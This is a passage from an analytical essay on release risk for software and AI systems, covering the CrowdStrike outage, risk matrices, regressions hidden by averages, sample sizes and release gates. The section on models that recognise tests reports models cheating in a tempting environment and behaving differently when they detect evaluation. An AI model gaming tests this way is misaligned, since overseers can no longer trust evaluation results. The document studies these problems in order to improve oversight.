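The last term in the formula is the time until someone stops the change, but the harm can continue well after that. In the CrowdStrike outage, computers that came online after 05:27 were safe, but withdrawing the file did not fix those that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the first remedy, which was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. Administrators had to do this by hand on every computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

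CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records a ten-day recovery from a release that lasted 78 minutes. The company introduced automated repairs on July 22. By July 24, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update. By July 29 it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

A better measure for such cases is the number of harmful events multiplied by their average duration. If the average machine was down for 24 hours (an invented figure), the update caused 8.5 million × 24 = 204 million machine-hours of downtime. If a simple restart had repaired each machine in six minutes, the same 8.5 million crashes would have caused 850,000 machine-hours, less than half a percent as much.

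*Reversibility* therefore covers both whether the operator can undo the change and whether anyone can undo its effects. Undoing the change is mostly an engineering matter, though Knight's attempt to do so shows that an earlier version can be more dangerous than the current one. Undoing the effects depends on what the system does. A web page that fails to load will usually load once the service is back. A mistaken trade needs another trade to offset it, at the new price. Nobody can recall a confidential record once strangers have read it, and no software repair could help the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes.

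These last kinds of effect need stricter treatment than the formula gives them, because the usual argument for releasing early and fixing mistakes quickly assumes that the mistakes can be fixed. A team's ability to roll back quickly should also count for less when such effects are possible. Before approving a release, someone can test the recovery procedure on a machine they have deliberately broken with the change. In CrowdStrike's case, this test would have shown that a machine that crashes during startup may never stay on long enough to receive the repair.

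### Severity-and-likelihood tables

Many organisations use a *risk matrix* instead of a calculation. They rate each risk by the cell it falls into in a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. A typical one, in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), has five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic.

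These tables appeal mainly because they are easy to read, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that they can mislead in several ways. One is that very different risks can share a cell. If a cell combines the register's 5–25% likelihood band with an invented severity band of £10 million to £100 million, the expected loss can be anything from £0.5 million to £25 million, a fiftyfold range. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

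A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one change has a 24% chance of causing a £9 million loss, and another has a 6% chance of causing an £11 million loss. Both fall in the 5–25% band, but the second gets the worse rating because it is in a higher severity band. Its expected loss is £0.66 million, compared with £2.16 million for the first. Cox showed that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Software releases probably often fit this pattern, since testing usually catches faults that are both frequent and severe.

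Placing a risk in a single cell also hides how uncertain the estimate is. After the CrowdStrike outage, the UK added "digital resilience failure" to its register. The government puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and the impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Those ranges span nine of the 25 cells, but the guide's chart shows the risk in only one.

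Defenders of the matrix value the discussion it starts. Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, argues that this discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix keeps a workshop on track. He accepts that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with it. Brown describes a trial at Google in which customers found the matrix easy to grasp, but most risks fell into the same "common, damaging" cell. The engineers could not explain why one risk mattered more than another, so they calculated expected losses instead.

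Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, goes further and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. For software, likelihood is hard to quantify. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which Smith quotes in a conference presentation, describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. A new version has no history of its own, and CrowdStrike's four successful files show that the history of earlier versions may be a poor guide. The EU's code of practice nevertheless calls for AI developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of every systemic risk they identify, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

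The most useful reply to Cox is to judge the worst plausible severity first and keep it separate from likelihood. The UK's planners do this with a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They do so to avoid comparing the best case of some risks with the worst case of others, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), officials write the scenario first, then score its likelihood and impact separately. They still enter the scores in a matrix, so Cox's objections to the ranking remain, but an approver can see that a disaster is possible even when someone has rated it unlikely.

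MIL-STD-882E drops likelihood from its table for software. The version Whitford presents classifies software by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control it has, from autonomous down to no effect on safety. Knight's router sent orders to the market with no person in between and could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would have belonged in the strictest category, however improbable its engineers thought a failure was.

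A team can use the basic formula to estimate the worst plausible severity of a release by setting the chance of failure to 1, using the planned exposure and assuming a slow response. CrowdStrike could have done this without knowing about field 21, because it knew roughly how many computers were online and that its sensor could crash them. Past losses are a much weaker guide. Before August 2012, Knight's worst recent accident had cost $7.5 million, and the one that month cost about 60 times as much.

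## Faults that average scores hide

Most test reports begin with an aggregate metric such as accuracy. A new version can score higher on that metric and still be unfit for release, because an average depends on how many cases the system got right, not which ones.

### Negative flips

Suppose a company tests two versions of a system on the same 10,000 cases. The old version gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,200, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. A case-by-case comparison gives four counts:

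| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,600 | 400 |
| **Old version wrong** | 600 | 400 |

The new version fixed 600 old errors and made 400 new ones, so 4% of cases got worse. That percentage can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone. They would be the same with any number of negative flips from 0, if the new version fixed 200 old errors and made no new ones, to 800, if it fixed all 1,000 old errors and made 800 new ones.

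*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the *negative flip rate* as the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 4% here. Some later papers divide instead by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 400 / 9,000 ≈ 4.4%, so it helps to check which rate a report uses.

One way to judge whether 4% is a lot is to compare it with the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent. The old version is right 90% of the time and the new one is wrong 8% of the time, so the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%. The actual rate is a little over half of that. Yan and colleagues use the ratio of actual to expected to compare updates with different error rates.

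A new model can get cases wrong that the old one got right, even when the design has not changed. Two copies of one image classifier, trained from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would break 5.2% of cases without changing the average. Developers can reduce these negative flips by penalising a new model during training for departing from the old one where the old one was right. In one experiment this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

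### People who have learned the old version

A new error can do more harm than an old one because people learn where a system fails and work around those failures. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects with the help of an AI assistant called Marvin. For each object, a worker could either work out the answer without Marvin and gain nothing, or accept Marvin's recommendation and gain 4 cents if it was right or lose 16 if it was wrong. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Workers could expect to make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

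Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. In one group, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern (for example, only small blue squares), and the teams' scores improved. In another, Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right, and the teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

The payoffs explain why. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80% of the recommendations and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In the extreme case, all of the new version's errors fall on objects for which the worker has learned to trust the recommendation. The worker still accepts 80% of the recommendations, but now accepts a wrong one for 15% of all objects, and the average gain falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

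The game was artificial, with deliberately high penalties. Scores settled again once workers had learned the new pattern, so at least part of the loss was probably temporary. Even a temporary loss matters in a hospital. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions about elderly patients. An update then raises the program's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are among the elderly, and the doctor has to relearn the program's limits while treating real patients.

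Their measure of *compatibility* is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It would be 8,600 / 9,000 ≈ 95.6% in the example above, but it can be far lower. When they retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility with the earlier version was only 40%. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.)

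A better model can disappoint its users even without an update. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from the answers they have seen to the tasks they expect a model to manage. Where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them.

### Updates of language models and agents

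*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models. The study put 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two open models, ten times each, and counted a change only if it was larger than the usual variation between runs. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but results improved on 321 questions and got worse on 270. In physics, more questions got worse than improved. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, results improved on 306 questions and got worse on 254. Law was the subject where more questions got worse than improved, although chance alone could have produced that many losses.

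Repeated runs help separate real changes from normal variation. When Cacioli compared the two Llama versions using a single answer to each question, a quarter of the apparent changes were within normal variation, and the comparison missed 42% of the real changes.

If a team could predict which answers an update will break, it could send only those to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict them on six updates, using signals such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' probabilities. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 named the howler monkey. No signal worked best across tasks and updates. Only one of three trials that sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model produced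 a clear net gain. For now, a team that wants to know what an update has broken has to run both versions on the same cases. Both studies used small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their rates may not hold for the strongest models.

Many chatbots also depend on a search component that fetches documents for the model to read. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) compared an older keyword-matching method with three newer replacements on three collections of questions. Each replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall, but failed on some questions where the old method had succeeded. On one set of 3,452 questions, the best replacement raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 questions and losing 63. When only the first result counted, the losses were much heavier, at between 8.6% and 37.5% of the old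 method's successes, depending on the replacement and the collection. A replacement could therefore be safe for a chatbot that reads ten passages but a poor choice for one that reads only the first.

Agents show larger losses. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) gave agents "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of office task, and compared the results with and without them. Over 18 comparisons, the skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, which cancelled 59% of the gains. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about financial documents, three sets of skills fixed 10, 11 and 12 tasks but broke 2, 4 and 7, respectively. The set that fixed the fewest had the best net result. Tank and Nama traced 81 failures on that type of task. In 14 of them, the agent had not opened any skill, and the short descriptions in its prompt alone seem to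 have changed what it did. They ran each task only once, so some of the changes between success and failure are probably due to chance.

Coding agents can also cause regressions when they edit software. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), in 37% to 55% of agents' first failures, depending on the model, the agent carried out the request but broke something it hadn't been asked to change.

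### Hidden subgroups

New errors do the most damage when they fall on the same people. Return to the 10,000 cases and suppose they are brain scans, 9,500 from common scanners and 500 from an older make:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Common scanners (9,500)** | 8,550 right (90%) | 8,930 right (94%) |
| **Older make (500)** | 450 right (90%) | 270 right (54%) |
| **All scans (10,000)** | 9,000 right (90%) | 9,200 right (92%) |

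The overall figures are the same as before, but errors on the older scanners have risen from 50 to 230. Each group affects the average in proportion to its size, so a 36-point drop in 5% of cases lowers the average by only 1.8 points, and a 4-point gain in the other 95% more than makes up for it. A hospital that owns only the older scanners would receive a program that is wrong almost half the time.

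The standard real example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, which *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, which is the usual treatment and is easy to see on an X-ray. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger and whom a hospital would most need it to find.

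Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Before testing, experts can label every subgroup they can think of. This showed that a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of fractures overall found only 90% of subtle ones, but the method misses any group the experts didn't think of. An expert can also look through the errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the drains. Finally, a program can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of cases in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error one, so a person comparing the two could have guessed the cause. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters revealed little.

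Later work has mostly identified further difficulties. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals usually check performance by recorded attributes, so they miss failures caused by image properties that are not in any clinical log. Clustering can also miss these failures, because it often relies on a network's internal representation of the images, and training pushes networks to ignore such variations. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the data developers have. A release report that finds no weak subgroup is therefore evidence only about the subgroups someone was able to define.

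### Rare and severe failures

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose 2 of the old version's 1,000 errors were serious, and 10 of the new version's 800 are. At the prices used earlier for a medical chatbot, £10 for a minor failure and £50,000 for a serious one, the old version's errors cost 998 × £10 + 2 × £50,000 ≈ £110,000. The new version's cost 790 × £10 + 10 × £50,000 ≈ £508,000, more than four times as much, even though there are a fifth fewer of them.

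A team could weight failures by severity in the score, but the result would then depend heavily on weights that somebody chose and that readers can't see in the final number. A separate count of serious failures is easier to check, but it needs far more test cases than an average, since a difference between 2 and 10 failures may be luck. A failure that never occurs in the test set will not show up in any score.

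### Measures that stand in for something else

A *proxy* is a metric that a team uses because what it wants is hard to measure. User approval is a common proxy for helpfulness. Suppose 30% of users' questions contain a mistaken belief, and users approve of 90% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that correct them. A chatbot that corrects every mistake gets 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% approval. One that always agrees gets 90%, but gives false answers to 30% of questions. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well with the users who tried it before the full launch.

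A direct measure of flattery is still a proxy, and it can hide a different fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a right answer because a user objects without giving a reason and correcting a wrong answer after a user supplies evidence. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on avoiding the first and fail completely at the second. A team that tests only for resistance to pressure could therefore approve a more stubborn chatbot, believing it to be more honest.

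Speed can mislead in the same way. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, after users had complained about long waits and its tests had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users turned out to prefer waiting longer for higher intelligence. The tests had measured intelligence and speed reasonably well, but they could not show how much intelligence was worth giving up for speed.

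### Two accounts from Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that evaluations missed. Between August and early September that year, these faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse, though the models themselves had not changed.

The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. The second fault, from August 25, made the models occasionally produce unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The third came from new code for choosing each next word. Engineers had removed an old workaround because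 they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and its removal exposed a deeper fault that sometimes discarded the most probable word.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to canary groups, but it failed to notice the faults, partly because averaging diluted their effect. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer (an invented figure), a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average by 0.16 points, far too little to stand out from ordinary variation. The company gives other reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can still count the answer as right. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed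 to contradict one another.

The average also hid how unevenly the harm fell. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to a wrong server, and their later messages were then likely to go there too. Most people had no trouble while a minority got one bad answer after another, but a mean over all requests would look the same if quality had declined slightly for everyone.

Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and began running them continuously on the servers that customers use. Continuous testing on those servers matters more for a fault like the misrouting, because even the most sensitive test will find nothing wrong if it reaches a correctly configured server.

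Seven months later, Anthropic published its account of the three Claude Code changes described earlier. Its evaluations had missed these faults too, but this time the faults were in the product built around the model, so the new checks on the servers may have worked as intended. Many staff had been using test builds of Claude Code instead of the public one, and two unrelated experiments masked the memory bug when engineers tried to reproduce it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure the effect of each. In both years, user complaints did more than any score to reveal the problem.

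### The case for averages

Average scores hide some faults, but they are still a better basis for approving a release than individual cases are, because they can be compared from one version to the next. A team that has promised a score of 92% cannot easily explain away 89%. Individual cases are easier to argue about. Almost any update to a learned system breaks something, so someone who wants to stop a release can always find an alarming example. Those who want to ship can dismiss each example as trivial, badly worded or unlikely to recur.

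A rule against all negative flips would also be absurd, since the only sure way to satisfy it is to keep the old version. Even reducing them can do more harm than good. Irankhah and Arif blended one of the new search methods with the old one, which cut the number of lost questions from 97 to 23. But the net gain fell from 1,177 questions to 873, so the blend gave up 378 improvements to prevent 74 losses. On another collection, blending improved both figures. Someone who never used the old version has no reason to care whether an error is new. For them, the more accurate version is better unless its errors are more serious or concentrated in a group they belong to.

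I would keep the average, then, and require other figures beside it that are just as hard to argue away. They should be figures that the team chose, with their pass marks, before it saw any results:

- **Cases fixed and cases broken**, as two separate counts, from several runs of each version. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliable comparison.
- **Results for each subgroup** that the team can define, with the number of cases in each and the change from the old version.
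- **Serious failures**, counted separately and never averaged with minor ones.
- **A counterweight to each proxy**, such as accuracy on questions where the user is mistaken, next to the approval rate.
- **A fixed set of cases that must keep working.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes building one from core tasks and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or the main documents change.
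- **For agents, the share of long jobs in which nothing broke.** *SWE-CI* (2026) calls this the zero-regression rate and counts a job as clean only if no test that once passed fails at any point.

An approver should also look at some of the answers, because people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simple game-playing program and then judged whether the updated version was better, knowing that it could be worse. They were best at noticing a worse version when they saw both versions side by side in a situation where the results differed most. Examples chosen this way exaggerate how much has changed, so an approver needs to see the counts too.

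## How much evidence a release needs

The amount of evidence a release needs depends on how rare its worst failures have to be. A test of 10,000 cases is enough to detect a two-point fall in accuracy, but it can easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 50,000 uses. A test report can therefore contain every figure an approver wants and still rest on too few cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and a team runs *n* independent trials that resemble real use. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the team sees no failures, *p* may still be above zero, but the team can reject any value that would have made this result unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5%. The cutoff is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln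 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the cutoff is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with that confidence, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. With 3,000, the bound is only one in 1,000, and the test would miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

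A single failure loosens the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The 95% means that a version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a failure about one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the release has a 95% chance of being safe.

### Matching evidence to harm

The tolerable failure rate depends on how many people will use the new version before anyone reconsiders it:

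clean trials needed ≈ 3 × uses in that period / failures the organisation can tolerate

The medical chatbot from the earlier example answers 1,000,000 questions an hour. If 1% of users have the new version for a day, that version will answer 240,000 questions. A company that could tolerate 24 harmful answers that day needs a failure rate below one in 10,000, and must run 30,000 trials without a failure to show it. If everyone has the new version, the same limit requires 3 million such trials. A company with less evidence can therefore start with a small release, provided someone watches those users closely.

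For irreversible harm, the tolerable number may be far below one. If the company would accept only a 1% chance of a death among those 240,000 answers, it would need 72 million clean trials by the formula. No team will run that many, so the company has to limit what the system can do, as a working loss limit would have done for Knight's router.

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a simpler scale for companies that use generative AI. It scores a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of a mistake from 1 to 4, then averages the two scores and rounds up to get the level of testing. Level 1 requires people to grade at least 100 units, such as sentences or tasks. Higher levels add repeated runs and confidence intervals, and level 4 adds adversarial tests and independent validation.

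The scale has two weaknesses. By the rule of three, 100 clean units rule out only failure rates above 3%. And because the formula averages the two scores, an assistant that only drafts text can never reach level 4, even if its mistakes could cause serious financial harm. Using the higher of the two scores would fix the second weakness.

### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three applies only when tests resemble real use. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 1,000 long conversations and never in short ones. If long conversations make up 10% of real use, the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If they make up only 1% of the test, the failure rate in the test is one in 100,000, and 30,000 trials have a 74% chance of missing the fault, the same as 3,000 realistic ones. Likewise, running CrowdStrike's automated tests a million times would have provided no evidence about field 21.

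The trials also have to be independent. Asking the same 100 questions 300 times each gives 30,000 results, but those results provide little evidence of how the system would answer other questions.

How much a clean result shows also depends on the grader, which for chatbots is often another model. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two models could detect answers that the supplied documents did not support. On 1,200 answers, the cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o reached 0.78 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. The cheaper model's output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible, so only a comparison with labelled answers revealed the problem. If a grader catches half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*.

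Unfamiliar faults are harder to notice than known ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 real ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only kinds more frequent than one in 35,000 responses. For a single known fault and a perfect grader, the rule of three would have given a limit of about one in 233,000.

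### Models that recognise tests

Recent models can often tell a test from real use, and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked which were tests. It identified 99–100% of the standard tests and wrongly labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, largely explained its judgements. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

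A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment that put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same opening line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

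Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

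Extra trials can't correct this kind of error. If a model fails five times as often in use as in a test it recognises, 30,000 clean trials support a bound of one in 2,000, not one in 10,000. But nobody knows the right factor for a new model, or even whether it will fail more or less often in use than in tests. Testers often check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and that method may be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

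### Showing that a new version is no worse

Most releases replace a version that already works, so the approver needs to know whether the new one is worse. In a *non-inferiority test*, the team sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

Suppose the old version gets 90% of 500 cases right, the new one gets 88% of another 500 right, and the non-inferiority margin is three percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500) ≈ 2.0 points. The observed loss is about one standard error, so it is not statistically significant. But the 95% upper bound on the loss is 2 + 1.645 × 2.0 ≈ 5.3 points, so the true loss could well exceed the margin and the new version fails the non-inferiority test.

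"No significant difference" means only that the test could not tell the versions apart, and a poor test makes that result more likely. With 50 cases for each version, even a fall from 90% to 78% would not be significant. With 10,000 cases each, a fall from 90% to 88% is clearly significant, but the new version still passes because the upper bound on the fall, 2.7 points, is within the limit the team agreed to accept. The approver then knows that the new version is worse, but acceptably so.

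The margin should therefore be based on the estimate of harm. For a chatbot that answers a million questions an hour, a three-point margin allows up to 30,000 more wrong answers an hour. This may be tolerable for trivial errors but not for dangerous ones, which need a separate, much smaller margin. Smaller margins require more test cases. If both versions have a true accuracy of 90%, giving the new one an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,240 cases per version with a three-point margin and about 11,000 with a one-point margin. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces these numbers.

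It also matters whether the evidence must show that a new version is acceptable or that it is worse. AGO, the release gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe, calculates the probability that the new version is worse by more than three points. By default, AGO blocks the release if that probability is at least 80% and sends it to a person if it is between 50% and 80%. A stricter setting starts human review at 40%. Even then, a version with a 39% chance of being that much worse passes this part of the gate, whereas a non-inferiority test would require that chance to be about 5% or less.

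In simulations with new versions that were five points worse, the stricter setting passed 22–35% of them, depending on the number of cases. A naive rule, which compared the two scores and allowed a three-point drop, passed 29–42%. AGO's default setting was no better, passing 30–44%. By a rough calculation, requiring a 5% chance or less would cut the bad passes to about 1% with 200 cases, but it would also pass only about a fifth of unchanged versions, while the stricter setting passed 76% of them. With so few cases, a gate must either let bad versions through or send many harmless ones to human reviewers, and only more evidence can reduce both errors.

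### Fixing the pass mark first

A pass mark limits the chance of approving a bad version only if the team sets it before seeing the results. Suppose a version fails once in 10,000 uses, which is just too often. The team plans 30,000 trials and will approve the version only if none fail, which gives it a 5% chance of passing. One trial fails. The team puts this down to bad luck and extends the test to 47,000 trials, where one failure would be acceptable. Either rule alone would pass the bad version 5% of the time, but switching from the first to the second after a failure raises that to 7.6%. Repeated submission raises the risk further. If developers submit the version five times with trivial edits and run a fresh test each time, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

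A recorded plan lets readers see how an analysis changed after the results came in, rather than only the final figure. In March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered predictions of how often it would misbehave, along with the statistical tests they would use. They revised the predictions after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found mistakes in the figures for the methods they were comparing with their own. Correcting these raised the *p*-value of their main favourable result (the chance of a result at least this favourable if their method had no real advantage) from 0.006 to 0.047. That is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they warn readers not to treat it as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

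Writing the marks down early also exposes mistakes in them. In a pilot at a large bank, Ali and colleagues gave each metric a minimum and a stricter target. They found that one target was looser than its minimum, and that one design had a model grade its own errors. In another test, Google's Gemini 2.5 found 80% of the policy items that reviewers had defined as missed or covered in a draft credit memo, but the target was more than 80%. Ali and colleagues recommend grading more items in such a case, which is sensible if the plan sets the number in advance.

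A pass mark set before testing can still be too low. The bank's target for capturing the key elements of a memo was 55%, and the two models scored 96% and 99%. An approver learns little from a mark that every candidate clears by 40 points. The team should raise the mark for the next release and record why. Raising it during the current release would mean setting it after seeing the results.

### Combining the results

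Most releases go through several tests, so the team also needs a rule for combining the results. In a *weighted total*, each result counts for a fixed share of one score, and a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and privacy 0.2. If accuracy rises by 10 points and privacy falls by 20, the total rises by 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 1 point. The new version scores higher even though it leaks more data, but a blocking criterion on privacy would still stop its release.

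Weighted totals also depend heavily on the weights, so someone who chooses them after seeing the scores can choose the winner. Ali and colleagues scored credit memos by Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 on six measures. With equal weights, Llama 4 wins by 2.59 to 2.45. If unsupported statements count for 30%, citations for 25% and the other four measures share the rest equally, Gemini 2.5 wins by 2.38 to 2.31. The paper reports a larger reversal, but the weights it lists add up to 115%.

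Each blocking criterion a team adds increases the chance of blocking a good version and the temptation to make exceptions. If a good version has a 95% chance of passing each criterion and the results are independent, it has only a 54% chance of passing twelve criteria, the number Waymo uses. A reasonable compromise, which Ali and colleagues also adopt, is to block only on measures tied to a serious harm and to use a weighted total to rank the versions that pass.

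They hypothesize that using blocking criteria instead of weighted averages leads to fewer approvals that later have to be reversed. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it.

### When evidence is missing

Suppose a test has 100 cases, the grader crashes on 40 of them, and the other 60 pass. The pass rate over the available results is 100%, but the true rate could be anything from 60% to 100%. The missing cases may also be the worst ones, because a long or garbled answer is more likely to crash a grader.

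In AGO, each case ends in one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. A missing result or an invalid grade can lead to review but never to a pass. Certain failures, such as leaking personal data, always block the release, even if someone has wrongly set that measure to be reported only. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly let graders answer "unknown", leave those answers out of the pass rate, and separately report the share of cases that received a verdict.

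Their own data show why the second number matters. They ran two versions of an agent that answers business questions for the online marketplace Thumbtack, 150 times each. The faster version made implausible numerical claims in three runs and the more capable one in 16, but this fivefold difference may overstate how much safer the faster version was. It gave up early in 73% of its runs and returned real data in only 21%, while the more capable version returned real data in 73%. If all the implausible claims came from runs with real data, the rates in those runs were about 10% and 15%.

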